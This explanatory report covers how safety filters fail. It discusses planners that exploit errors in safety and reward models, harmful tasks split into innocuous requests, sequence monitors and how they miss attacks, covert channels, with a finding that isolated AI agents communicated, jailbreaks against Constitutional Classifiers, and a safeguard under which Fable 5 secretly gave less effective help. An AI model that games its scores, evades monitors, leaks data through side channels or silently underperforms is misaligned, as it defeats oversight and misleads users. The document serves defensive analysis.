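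Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, ran a similar test with a simulated robot arm. The planner proposed several short movements, and a simulator with deliberate errors predicted the result of each. In one analysis, the robot took the movement with the most task progress among those predicted to be safe. When the predicted object positions had random errors of about 10 cm, unsafe choices rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Part of this increase may come from situations in which none of the first five candidates passed, which the researchers did not count.

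Over whole episodes, more search still helped a little. Across 60 tasks, with a selection rule that weighed predicted safety against progress, going from 1 to 75 candidates lowered the share of episodes with a violation from 10.3 to 9.1 percent. With an accurate simulator, the same increase lowered it to 4.5 percent, so the simulator's errors removed about four fifths of the benefit. In some groups of tasks, more search increased violations. In one group involving human safety, where the simulated arm responded too strongly to commands, violations rose from 10 to 18 percent between 30 and 75 candidates. The researchers selected this group because it showed the effect clearly, and its two percentages are each based on only 50 episodes.

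The effect of an error also depends on its type. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tested a planner that had the exact distance to every obstacle but a model of its own speed that was wrong by 80 percent. It broke its constraints in three of five runs. When the errors were in the distances instead, the planner became overcautious.

Thind and colleagues separated the effect of the optimiser's selection from the effect of being near the edge. They used margins calibrated to cover 90 percent of random decisions, but coverage fell as low as 17 percent among the decisions the optimiser chose. In almost every run, coverage was 12 to 70 percentage points lower for the chosen decisions than for random decisions equally close to the edge. In a separate test on three engineering problems, 37 to 51 percent of the chosen decisions broke the true constraint when no margin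 was used, and 35 to 49 percent did when one was used.

Planners can exploit errors in a learned task score in the same way. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, gave planners a reward model learned from human preferences. The model agreed with 75 to 97 percent of the preferences held back for testing, but searching harder reduced the true return by up to 76 percent. In one task, the robot failed to open a drawer in all 20 runs, while the imitation policy the search started from opened it in all 10. The problem persisted when the planner used a learned dynamics model instead of the true simulator.

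More candidate actions can also make a filtered system safer. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) varied the number of candidates from 1 to 64 under a learned filter, and safety costs stayed within the limit on all five simulated tasks. For a hopping robot, going from 1 to 16 candidates lowered the normalised cost from 0.40 to zero and raised the return from 0.50 to 0.83. A single candidate may be unacceptable, so the first few extra candidates can help even if a very large number would be harmful.

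### Training behind a filter

Training is a slower form of search. If the filter misses an unsafe action that earns a high reward, the policy may learn to propose it more often. In several experiments, however, training behind a filter reduced violations.

Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car on two tasks with two kinds of filter. The first applied the usual fallback test in a simulator, with stopping as the fallback's goal, and allowed no violations in any of the five training runs per task. The second relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two learning methods without a filter. Both filtered policies performed at least as well as the unfiltered ones. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent with a shield rarely slipped into lava, while one without a shield learned the task reasonably well but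 kept slipping throughout training.

These experiments compare total violations with and without a filter. The total can fall even if training steers the optimiser towards the filter's remaining errors, because the filter prevents the many failures that occur during early trial and error.

Training with the filter also lets the policy adapt to interventions. After such training, the controller that had come to rest on the boundary no longer stopped there. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter during training and deployment so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. But Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig warn in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) that the policy can also become dependent on the filter. *CBF-RL* (2025) tries to prevent this by also rewarding safer actions. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs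 without a filter.

### Penalties for relying on the filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recommend subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction. This encourages the policy to propose actions that need no correction. In a test with a real drone, a policy trained this way followed its path more smoothly than one trained without the filter.

However, the penalty applies only when the filter corrects an action, so an unsafe action that the filter misses carries no penalty. The penalty could even make such actions relatively more attractive, because it lowers the reward only for the unsafe actions that the filter catches.

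Thind and colleagues tried a penalty that does not depend on the filter and pulls the optimiser towards a decision known to be safe. As they increased the penalty, the margin's coverage of the chosen decisions reached 100 percent in 28 of 30 runs. But a strong pull towards one decision leaves the optimiser little room to pursue the task.

### Larger margins and margins that vary

When the margin is made larger, the optimiser shifts to decisions at the new limit. When Thind and colleagues tightened the calibration from 10 to 1 percent, the margin covered the chosen decisions for one type of model, but those decisions scored 20 to 26 percent worse on their objectives. For a neural network, coverage still fell short by 3 to 23 percentage points.

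A margin can instead be larger where the model is likely to be wrong. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) proposes a margin proportional to the estimate's uncertainty. Thind and colleagues compared such margins on their three problems, adjusting each so that it reduced the optimiser's objective by the same amount. The table shows how often the chosen decision was unsafe.

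| Margin | Methane reactor | Chemical plant | Water network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to estimated error | 33% | 34% | 44% |
| Same increase everywhere | 26% | 20% | 22% |
| Fitted to errors at chosen decisions | 7% | 8% | 10% |

The margin based on estimated error did worse than a uniform one, probably because the model of the error came from ordinary data and was also unreliable where the optimiser ended up. The margin fitted to the optimiser's own choices did much better, although three other methods slightly outperformed it on the water network, where the learned model was most accurate.

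### Calibrating on the planner's own choices

A conformal limit on misses holds only if the calibration cases are exchangeable with the cases in use, and random actions are not exchangeable with an optimiser's output. Thind and colleagues prove that reweighting the random cases does not help when the optimiser's choices lie exactly on the edge, because a random sample contains practically no cases there to reweight.

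They therefore fix the margin first, let the optimiser solve 300 new tasks with that margin, and check each decision against the true constraint. For a target of at most 12 percent unsafe decisions, they certify the margin if no more than 19 of the 300 are unsafe. They tested 22 certified margins on another 200 tasks each, and the highest rate of unsafe decisions was 5 percent. Eight rejected margins had rates of 13 to 20 percent.

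Choosing and certifying one margin took 1,800 runs of the simulator. A target of 12 percent is far too lenient for most safety filters. Certifying a rate of 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence would take about 3,000 decisions without a violation, even for a single fixed margin. The certificate also applies only to the optimiser and mix of tasks used in the test. A stronger optimiser could find errors that the tested one did not, so it would need a new certificate.

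### Limiting the search

The remaining approach is to make the planner select less aggressively. In the example with 10,000 actions, the planner could choose at random from the best tenth of the accepted actions. Even if all 10 unsafe actions were in that tenth, the choice would be unsafe about 1 percent of the time instead of always. The planner would give up some payoff.

Wachi and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. Let κ be the unsafe share of accepted actions, and let C measure how strongly the planner concentrates on a few of them, with C = 1 for a random choice. The probability of an unsafe choice is then at most

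κ + √((C − 1)κ(1 − κ)).

Choosing from the best tenth gives C = 10 and a limit of 9.8 percent. This is looser than the 1 percent from direct counting because the formula covers every selection rule with the same C. The limit does not depend on the number of candidates, but it cannot remove unsafe actions the filter has already accepted.

Bakshi and Bose derive how hard a planner should search, given the size of the reward model's errors on the planner's own proposals. They estimated these errors from 100 ranked pairs of proposals. On two tasks, the resulting planner kept 86 to 94 percent of the imitation policy's return. This made it the safest remedy they tested, but it was too cautious where search would have helped. It also cannot detect a bias that the reward model shares with the person who ranks the pairs.

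Limits on the search can be hard to set. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review, warns against stopping when the estimated reward levels off, because the true reward may already be falling. Khattar and colleagues tried choosing candidates at random, favouring those with high scores. With 75 candidates, the best settings lowered violations from 7.8 to 5.2 percent when the simulated arm responded too weakly and from 9.5 to 7.2 percent when it responded too strongly, but no single setting was best for every type of error. Limited selection can also be worse than taking the top candidate. With the second reward model in the language-model experiment, the limited method of Wachi and colleagues chose harmful responses 8.7 percent of the time, while taking the top candidate did so 6.8 percent of the time, because that reward model already ranked most harmful responses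 below the safe ones.

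## Harm through permitted sequences and unobserved channels

A series of actions can do harm even if each one is harmless by itself. For example, a bank's filter that blocks any transfer above $1,000 will permit fifty transfers of $900 to the same account, and all fifty decisions are correct by its own rule. An action can also do harm by a route that the filter doesn't check.

### What a filter has to remember

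The bank's filter could prevent this by keeping a running total. Without one, the first transfer and the fiftieth have the same description, so the filter has to treat them alike.

Filters for vehicles and robots can often do without memory because the physical state already sums up the relevant past. A car's speed results from all its earlier braking and accelerating, so a filter that measures the speed doesn't need to know how the car reached it. In software, by contrast, a request to send a message doesn't show whether the program read a confidential file an hour earlier.

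Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, gives the example of a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. Reading and sending are each harmless alone. A filter without memory cannot tell whether the program has already read a file, so it must either permit all messages or block them all. One bit of memory is enough to enforce the rule exactly. The filter uses it to record whether the program has read a file, and blocks messages only if it has. Shields computed from temporal-logic rules carry the same kind of memory from step to step.

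Schneider also shows that such a filter can enforce only certain rules, however much memory it has. The filter observes the steps of one run of a program and halts the program before a step that would break the rule. It can therefore enforce a rule only if the rule applies to each run without reference to other runs. Every violation must also be detectable after a finite number of steps, and no later step may be able to make up for it. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties.

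The rule "every customer who pays eventually receives the service" is not a safety property, because no finite history can violate it. However long a customer has waited, the seller may still deliver. After the seller takes the money, a filter can block every action except delivery, but the seller can still do nothing.

A deadline would make violations show up in finite time, but a filter may still be unable to prevent them. Schneider considers a rule that nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A filter can't enforce this rule, because it can halt a program but can't stop time from passing. Basin and colleagues (2012) refine the theory by separating the actions a filter can stop from those it can only observe. A car's filter has the same limitation, because it controls the brakes but not the car's momentum.

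Later work gave filters more options than halting. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), which is about industrial controllers, describes filters that can drop actions, insert them, or do both. Those that do both, called edit automata, can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. In the example of the seller, an edit automaton could hold back each payment and release it only after the seller delivers. This works because the payment can be delayed, which usually isn't possible with a steering command.

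Safety properties are also easy to combine. If each of several filters enforces one rule, a program that passes all of them obeys all the rules. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) builds a monitor for an operating system kernel this way. Each rule has its own small automaton, the automata share one record of past events, and the monitor reports a violation if any of its safety automata does.

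### Rules about what else could have happened

Even a complete record of one run is not enough to check some requirements. One example is the requirement that no secret influences a program's output. If the secret is 1 and the program outputs 1, it may have copied the secret, or it may output 1 every time. To find out which, one has to know what it would have output if the secret had been 0.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term for such requirements. A hyperproperty specifies which sets of runs are acceptable, rather than which individual runs, so it applies to a system as a whole. One example is noninterference, which requires that commands from users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users observe. Another is a limit on the average response time over all runs, which allows a slow run if enough of the others are fast.

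Blocking additional runs never breaks a safety property, but it can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. If a filter blocks every output that differs from the secret, all the remaining runs were possible before, but the output now always equals the secret. A real filter can leak information in the same way if its refusals depend on confidential data, because users can observe a refusal.

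Engineers can test whether a secret influences a program's public outputs by running the program twice with the same public inputs and different secrets. If the program is deterministic and the outputs differ, the secret has influenced them. Matching outputs don't rule out influence, because another pair of secrets might still produce a difference. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) reviews formal languages for requirements that compare multiple runs, and algorithms for monitoring systems and verifying them in advance.

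To prevent information flow, a filter that observes only one run has to enforce a stricter rule. Schneider points out that such a rule guarantees the absence of information flow but also forbids other things. For example, "no messages after reading a file" stops a program from leaking the file in a message, but it also stops every harmless message sent after the read.

### Two averages that reveal a salary

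Suppose a company lets its analysts look up average salaries, and a filter refuses any average over fewer than five people. An analyst asks for the average salary of a team of ten, which is $52,000, and then for the average of nine of them, which is $48,000. The tenth person earns

10 × 52,000 − 9 × 48,000 = $88,000.

Both queries obey the rule. A filter that stored the first could refuse the second, but it would have to check each new query against every combination of earlier answers. It would also have no record of what the analyst learned elsewhere. For example, the average of the nine might be in a report from the month before the tenth person joined, or two analysts might ask one question each and compare the answers. Refusing only in sensitive cases would not work either. If the filter refused the second query whenever the tenth salary was above $80,000, a refusal would reveal that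 the salary was above that amount.

A method called differential privacy avoids these problems by adding random noise to every answer and limiting the total amount that the answers can reveal. Let D and D′ be two versions of the salary data that differ in one person's salary. A way of answering a query has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

P(answer in S, given D) ≤ e^ε × P(answer in S, given D′).

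This condition compares what would happen with different data, so no single run can show whether it holds. But designers can prove in advance that a particular way of adding noise satisfies it. The total privacy loss from several queries is at most the sum of their separate losses, so the filter only has to keep a running total and refuse any query that would push it over a fixed budget. The filter can apply this rule using only the history of the current run.

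Suppose all salaries lie between 0 and $200,000, and the company splits a privacy budget of 1 equally between two queries. One person's salary can change the average of ten by at most $20,000. For each query, the standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 20,000/0.5 = $40,000 and a standard deviation of about $57,000. Even an analyst who knew the other nine salaries could calculate the tenth only with an error of about $570,000. This protects the salary, but an average of $52,000 with an error of about $57,000 is useless.

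Large groups need much less noise. With 10,000 employees, noise with a standard deviation of $57 gives the same protection. The error grows with the number of queries. If there are 20, each can use only 0.05 of the budget, which raises the error to about $570. Once the queries have used up the budget, the filter has to refuse all further ones, even harmless ones.

Someone has to choose the budget. With a budget of 1, the answers can change the odds between any two possible values of one salary by a factor of at most e (about 2.7) for an observer who knows all the other salaries. The budget also has to be attached to the data, because two analysts with separate budgets could pool their answers and learn more than either budget permits. But if all analysts share one budget, one analyst who asks many questions can use it up.

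### Harmful tasks divided into ordinary requests

Similarly, a user of an AI service can split a harmful task into requests that each look ordinary, and a classifier that checks one request at a time may have no grounds to flag any of them.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group, which the company considers Chinese and state-sponsored, used its model Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The group's software divided its attacks into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025. According to the report, the sustained nature of the activity eventually triggered detection, and this is a feature of the whole sequence rather than of any single request.

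The report is a developer's account of its own safeguards, and it can describe only activity that the company found. It doesn't estimate how many similar operations went undetected or how many legitimate users the same methods would flag. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that the way of operating seen in this case had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

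### Monitors that judge whole conversations

A simple sequence monitor adds up the danger scores of individual requests and raises an alarm when the total is too high. This works if each step of a harmful sequence is at least slightly suspicious. In the salary example, each query would score zero, so the total would also be zero. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports tests in which a monitor of this type detected only 12 percent of successful attacks and flagged 15 percent of harmless conversations.

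The alternative is to have a language model assess the conversation as a whole. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared several such monitors on simulated transcripts of an AI agent. In some transcripts, the user split a harmful task into 3 to 13 requests. In others, the user was innocent, and the harmful instruction was in an email or other material the agent read while working. The table shows how many harmful transcripts each monitor caught when allowed to flag at most 10 percent of the harmless ones.

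| What the monitor assessed | Divided tasks caught | Divided tasks with a well-timed first alarm | Instructions in emails and other data caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 96% | 17% | Could not meet the 10% limit |
| The agent's current action, given the whole conversation | 94% | 43% | 99.7% |
| Passages extracted from the conversation | 93% | 50% | 99.5% |

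Access to the conversation cut misses on divided tasks from 22 percent to between 4 and 7 percent. The monitor without access probably still caught most of them because the agent often took an openly harmful step before completing the task. It would do worse on a task like the salary example, where no single step is harmful.

An alarm counted as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before the user's goal was complete. Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early, often during preparations. An early alarm still prevents the harm if it stops the agent. But the agent has not yet done anything harmful, so the monitor may be reacting to features that many innocent conversations share. The timing figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data. With thresholds from separate data, the figures for divided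 tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

The last column shows that a longer history doesn't help if the monitor assesses the wrong thing. Both the harmful and the harmless transcripts contain the harmful instruction, and they differ only in whether the agent obeys it. The monitor that assessed the overall intent could hardly distinguish them, and even at its best threshold it flagged 63 percent of the harmless ones. The monitor that assessed the agent's action caught nearly all the harmful ones.

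Even monitors of this second type reacted partly to how harmful a conversation sounded. When the agent refused instead of taking its first harmful step, they still raised an alarm in 28 to 48 percent of cases with most of the models tested.

One language model wrote all the agent's messages and simulated its tools, and other models labelled where the harm in the divided tasks began. Pramod and colleagues also caution that good results on their benchmark do not show how a monitor would perform against someone who tries to evade it. The high detection rates are therefore weak evidence about a case like the espionage campaign.

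History matters even more when an agent operates a computer through clicks and keystrokes. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that monitors detected fewer malicious tasks in this setting, probably because single low-level actions carry too little context. In one example, a monitor that received only the agent's actions classified a covert file transfer as harmless, but a monitor that also received the agent's written reasoning detected it.

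### Memory across conversations and accounts

A monitor that covers only one conversation keeps no information from earlier ones. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors that store up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, which a language model assesses together.

A standard guard model that judged single requests from divided tasks had an AUROC of 0.60, barely better than guessing. Training it on such requests raised this to 0.76, and adding the memory raised it to 0.79. A larger general model improved from 0.71 to 0.86 with the memory. The larger model may have gained more because it is better at working out what several requests could achieve together. At an AUROC of 0.86, a randomly chosen harmful user would still score lower than a randomly chosen harmless one about one time in seven.

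The method assumes that the company can trace all of a person's requests to that person. If the requests are spread across several accounts, or across models from different companies, no single memory contains the whole task. Companies could combine their records, but they would have to keep and share far more information about what people ask. Pramod and colleagues already describe a monitor as a form of surveillance, and most of the people monitored have done nothing wrong.

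A budget would be harder to apply here than to salaries, because designers can prove how privacy losses add up but have no comparable measure of how much a series of answers contributes to a dangerous task. A company can limit the number of requests on a sensitive topic, but a legitimate researcher may ask many more questions than someone who needs only one missing step.

### Routes that the filter does not guard

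Suppose a warehouse robot has a filter that prevents it from colliding with anyone. The robot stops in a corridor, and people walk around it through a forklift lane, where a forklift could hit them. The filter's guarantee still holds because it covers only the robot's own collisions. The robot has endangered people through a side channel, a route by which actions have effects that the filter neither observes nor models.

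*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking the program's messages is not enough, because the program could store the data somewhere the owner can read later, or encode it in the bill that the owner receives for the program's use. It could also convey data through its effect on the computer's speed. Lampson calls this a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for communication.

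A proof about a filter that checks messages can be correct without covering these other routes. The rule against sending messages after reading a file has the same weakness, because it depends on a definition of "send". Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target", and the definition has to include them all. Lampson doubted that anyone would ever find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. The problem also occurs in practice. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another.

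### Labels and fewer channels

One remedy is information-flow control, which tracks confidential data instead of guarding particular output channels. It labels the data and everything a program computes from it, and a filter blocks labelled data from leaving. A program that has read a confidential file can still send unrelated messages.

The labels also have to cover information that leaks without being copied. If a program sends a message only when a secret bit is 1, the absence of a message reveals a 0, even though no labelled data has left. Designers therefore also have to restrict actions that depend on a decision involving a secret, so the restrictions tend to spread. They spread furthest with a language model, because any word it writes may depend on anything it has read. Everything it writes after reading a confidential document has to carry the label, which has the same effect as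 the original rule against sending messages after reading a file. Designers can relax this restriction by using two separate copies of the model, one that reads confidential documents and one that sends messages, or by having a person approve each output that leaves.

The other remedy is to reduce the number of channels. Lampson notes that a program is safely confined if it can't call any other program, but considers this impractical because it would forbid even ordinary requests to the operating system. A less strict rule allows calls to programs that the customer trusts, and to others only if they are confined too. For an AI agent, this rule would apply to every tool it uses. Lampson also requires that a confined program keep no memory between uses, since it could otherwise collect data during one use and hand it over during another. An agent that keeps notes from one task to the next does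 not meet this condition.

Covert channels are harder to remove because they are by-products of ordinary operation. The operating system can hide a program's effect on the computer's speed by deliberately slowing it down or adding meaningless activity, but this can be inefficient. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggests limiting how much information a channel can carry, which is more efficient. Whether this is enough depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, a one-terabyte file would take about 250,000 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes.

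## False alarms and the loosening of filters

Many remedies for a filter's errors make it refuse more often. Wider margins, stricter thresholds and labels on confidential data all cause it to block some harmless actions. The people who run the filter hear about those refusals every day but seldom about the harm it prevented, so sooner or later somebody asks them to relax it.

Operators can reduce a filter's refusals in several ways. Loosening the threshold makes the filter refuse less and miss more. Exempting certain users leaves the filter unchanged for everyone else. Improving the filter can reduce both misses and false alarms. A falling refusal rate doesn't show which of these has happened.

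### Fifty false alarms for every harmful request

Suppose an AI service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so under 2 percent of the flagged requests are harmful.

Most flagged requests are harmless, even though both error rates are low, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 10,000 to one. If staff spent two minutes on each flagged request, they would need 170 hours to find the 95 harmful ones. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01 percent.

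Uncertainty increases false alarms further. Suppose the danger scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution, and the designers suspect that new kinds of harmful request score half a standard deviation lower than the ones they tested. To be sure of still catching 95 percent of harmful requests, they have to lower the threshold by the same amount. False alarms then rise from 0.5 to 1.9 percent, or about 19,000 per million requests, even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Similarly, the car that allows for slippery roads brakes earlier than necessary on dry asphalt, 50 m from the wall. A filter also has to refuse more when its description omits the relevant fact.

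### Alerts that doctors override

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors when an order conflicts with a patient's allergies or other drugs. Doctors can usually override the warning, so their behaviour shows what people do with a filter that raises too many alarms. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts.

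Many overrides are correct. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, found that clinicians overrode 53 percent of about 157,000 alerts. The researchers examined a sample of the overrides and judged about half appropriate. The other half are worrying because they can let dangerous orders through. If staff dismissed 90 percent of alarms without reading them, a filter that detected 95 of 100 dangerous orders would stop only nine or ten.

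### The second that Uber's car waited

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

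For the next second, the software deliberately held back the brakes. This pause, which Uber called "action suppression", applied whenever avoiding a collision required hard braking. It gave the software time to verify the hazard or the human operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the pause began. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the pause because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. Hard braking in traffic does carry a risk of being hit from behind. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times, although that number doesn't show whether needless braking played a part.

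After the pause, another rule took effect. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gently instead of braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The car had travelled about 22 m since the software recognised the emergency. Over that distance, steady braking at the software's limit of 7 m/s² would have slowed it to about 18 mph. But Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up, and under that limit the car would have been going about 35 mph. Removing the pause alone would have changed little, because the other restrictions on hard braking would have remained.

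The Volvo's emergency braking was also switched off, but for different reasons. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming ideal sensors. In these simulations, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 cases and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

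The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone. It also criticised how Uber managed safety. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during automated driving, allowed hard braking to lessen an unavoidable impact, and changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed. The last change addresses the original error and could improve predictions without making the car brake for more harmless objects.

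### A filter that waits until the last moment

The designers of the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system treated false alarms as a central problem from the start. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would not tolerate a system that kept pulling them away from the ground. The designers therefore ranked doing no harm first among the system's requirements, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third.

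The ground collision avoidance system repeatedly predicts the path of its recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a map of the terrain. It takes over only when the manoeuvre is about to become too late, by which time an alert pilot would normally have pulled up. In 2016, for example, it rescued an unconscious student pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report that his instructor's first radio call to recover came at 12,500 feet and the second at 11,000. The system took over at about the time of the third call, at 9,000 feet.

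By the early 2020s, the US Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. The number of rescues doesn't give the miss rate, but each rescue is strong evidence that the system prevented a crash, because an F-16 diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed without it.

To avoid false alarms, Uber's software and the F-16's system both delayed intervening. The F-16's system waits only while it predicts that its fallback will still work, whereas Uber's software waited one second even if the car needed that time to avoid a collision.

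### Constitutional Classifiers from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic tried to improve a filter instead of loosening it with its Constitutional Classifiers. The company trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what its models may help with. The classifiers mainly guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

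An early prototype of Anthropic's safety filter resisted attacks but refused too many harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* presented a more practical version in 2025. In automated tests, this version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards) from 86 to 4.4 percent. It required 23.7 percent more computation. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

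*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company then changed the design. The 2025 version used separate classifiers for requests and responses. Attackers exploited this by getting the model to disguise its answers, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that they looked harmless to a classifier that wasn't given the request. The new "exchange classifier" evaluates the response together with the request, so it works from a better description of the situation. It made successful attacks rarer but cost 50 percent more to run.

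The researchers offset this drawback with a cascade of two classifiers. The first needs little computing and screens every exchange. It passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which decides whether to refuse. A false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computing, so that stage can flag far more exchanges than a filter that refuses directly. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple classifier that uses the guarded model's internal representations. According to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, the probe flags about 5.5 percent of exchanges. Of a million exchanges, about 55,000 get a second check and about 500 end in a refusal.

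The table shows how many serious vulnerabilities hired attackers found in each design.

| Design | Vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Computing cost (exchange classifier = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 67 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 100 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 19 |
| Cascade with probes | 1 | 198,000 | 2.5 |

The fall in cost is clear, but the gains in robustness are less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the two-stage cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce 1.7 vulnerabilities, so finding only one is weak evidence that the probes made the system safer. Experts outside the bounty programme also broke the two-stage cascade with universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. Nobody had found one for the final version when the company announced it.

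Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests over a month of real traffic. In the example of a million requests, that rate would mean 500 false alarms instead of 5,000. If the filter still caught 95 percent of harmful requests, about 16 percent of its flags would be correct, compared with under 2 percent before. However, few ordinary requests involve topics close to weapons of mass destruction. A low refusal rate is much harder to achieve in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions.

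### The safeguards on Fable 5

Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026, when it released Fable 5, a model it considered too capable in hacking and biology for general use without new safeguards. Its classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user was notified of the switch. Because wrongly flagged users still got an answer, false alarms did less damage than refusals would have. Anthropic said it had set the classifiers stricter than ideal so it could release the model sooner.

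The company reported that fallbacks occurred in less than 5 percent of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes justified fallbacks, so it is not a false-alarm rate. But probably far fewer than 5 percent of users are harmful, so if the fallback rate was close to 5 percent, most fallbacks affected people with harmless purposes.

Fallbacks were also unevenly distributed, which an average over all sessions hides. A tester quoted by SecurityBrief US found that terms central to routine defensive work, such as CVEs (catalogue entries for known vulnerabilities), often triggered a fallback. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100 percent on one programming benchmark, which made it impossible to measure Fable 5's own performance there.

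Under one safeguard, Fable 5 was initially to give less effective help with some requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. People can't report a false alarm they don't know about. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* records that, after an outcry, the company apologised and made these interventions visible.

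There was also pressure to make the filters stricter. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for all users and trained a new classifier in response. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. The company restored access on 1 July.

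The miss that led to this tightening may have done little harm. In one case, the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit a vulnerability, but Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic says its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, so that someone who gets slightly past a classifier gets only these requests answered. It considers the Amazon technique a borderline case of this kind.

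In August, Anthropic made the biology classifier more permissive by rewriting its rules with advice from experts and retraining it on new data. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly reach Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model. Anthropic checked that the classifier still "generally" triggered on dangerous material but gave no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether it now misses more of that material.

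The next version, Fable 5.1, combined better detection with a change in the rules. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its coding tool. Part of the reduction comes from allowing users to search for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits. This change narrows what the filter forbids but doesn't make it better at telling attackers from defenders. Anthropic also says in the model's documentation that it chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking. More capable models can therefore need stricter filters even as the classifiers improve.

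### Exemptions for verified users

A program's owner and a thief may send identically worded requests to test it for weaknesses. Knowing who is asking can help distinguish them. Suppose 3,000 of the 5,000 false alarms in the earlier example affect security professionals and biologists. Exempting these users would remove 60 percent of the false alarms without changing the filter's decisions about anyone else. But an attacker who took over an exempt account would then face fewer obstacles.

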